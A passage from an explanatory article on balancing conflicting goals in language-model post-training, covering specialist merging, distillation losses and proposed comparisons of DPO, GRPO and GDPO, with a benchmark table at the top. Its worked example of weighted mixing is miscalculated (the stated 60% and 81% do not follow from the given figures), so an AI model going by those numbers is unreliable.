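| Terminal Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 44.5 | 54.0 | 50.0 | 173% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 65.8 | 71.7 | 72.5 | 88% |
| BrowseComp | 31.0 | 44.4 | 51.0 | 67% |
| LiveCodeBench | 87.4 | 89.0 | 92.4 | 32% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | 25.6 | 26.7 | 32.1 | 17% |

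These gains don't measure how much the tasks conflicted, because many of the specialists had also received extra data and training. Mixed reinforcement learning had raised scores on ten of the eleven tests NVIDIA reported and lowered the other by only 0.6 points. Merging worked less well when a specialist had learned reasoning that the student rarely produced, and badly when teacher and student came from different training pipelines. A brief round of imitation before merging raised the merged model's BrowseComp score from 33.0 to 44.4.

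DeepSeek went further. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), distillation "entirely replaced" the company's mixed reinforcement-learning stage. The training loss is

sum over specialists i of wᵢ · KL( π ‖ πᵢ )

with weights that usually reflect each specialist's importance. This is another weighted sum. Suppose one specialist would write answer A rather than B 90% of the time and another would do so 20% of the time. If both apply to the same prompt, equal weights lead to a model that writes A 60% of the time, and weights of 0.8 and 0.2 lead to 81%.

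Sending each prompt to one specialist avoids that compromise, but someone must decide which specialist should handle a medical question that needs both helpfulness and caution. Merging is therefore better suited to conflicts between separate tasks than to conflicting goals for one answer. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists how to choose a teacher, how to weight it and how to handle conflicts as decisions developers still have to make. NVIDIA found in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) that some test scores peaked within a few steps of merging and then declined while others were still improving.

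*Micius-Flash* (2026) continued the practice by merging four specialists, but Lambert lists Kimi K2.5, GLM-5 and Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 among the 2026 models whose developers used other recipes. Finbarr Timbers, his guest on Interconnects, suspects that some changes in training recipes owe more to fashion than to rigorous experiments.

### The missing head-to-head test

Neither these studies nor the earlier ones on multi-objective DPO trained DPO and GRPO on the same conflicting goals with equal data and compute. The closest comparisons tested MODPO and MO-ODPO against older forms of reinforcement learning, and their results don't favour reinforcement learning. But both comparisons used small models and two main goals, and both predate GDPO.

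A fair comparison of online DPO, GRPO and GDPO would use the same starting model, prompts, scorers and number of sampled answers for each. It would also need weights tuned for each method and independent judges to rate every goal separately. Lanchantin and colleagues' comparison of DPO and GRPO on mathematics and everyday requests had much of this design, but each answer received only one reward. Adding a second, conflicting reward would provide the missing test of how well the methods balance objectives.
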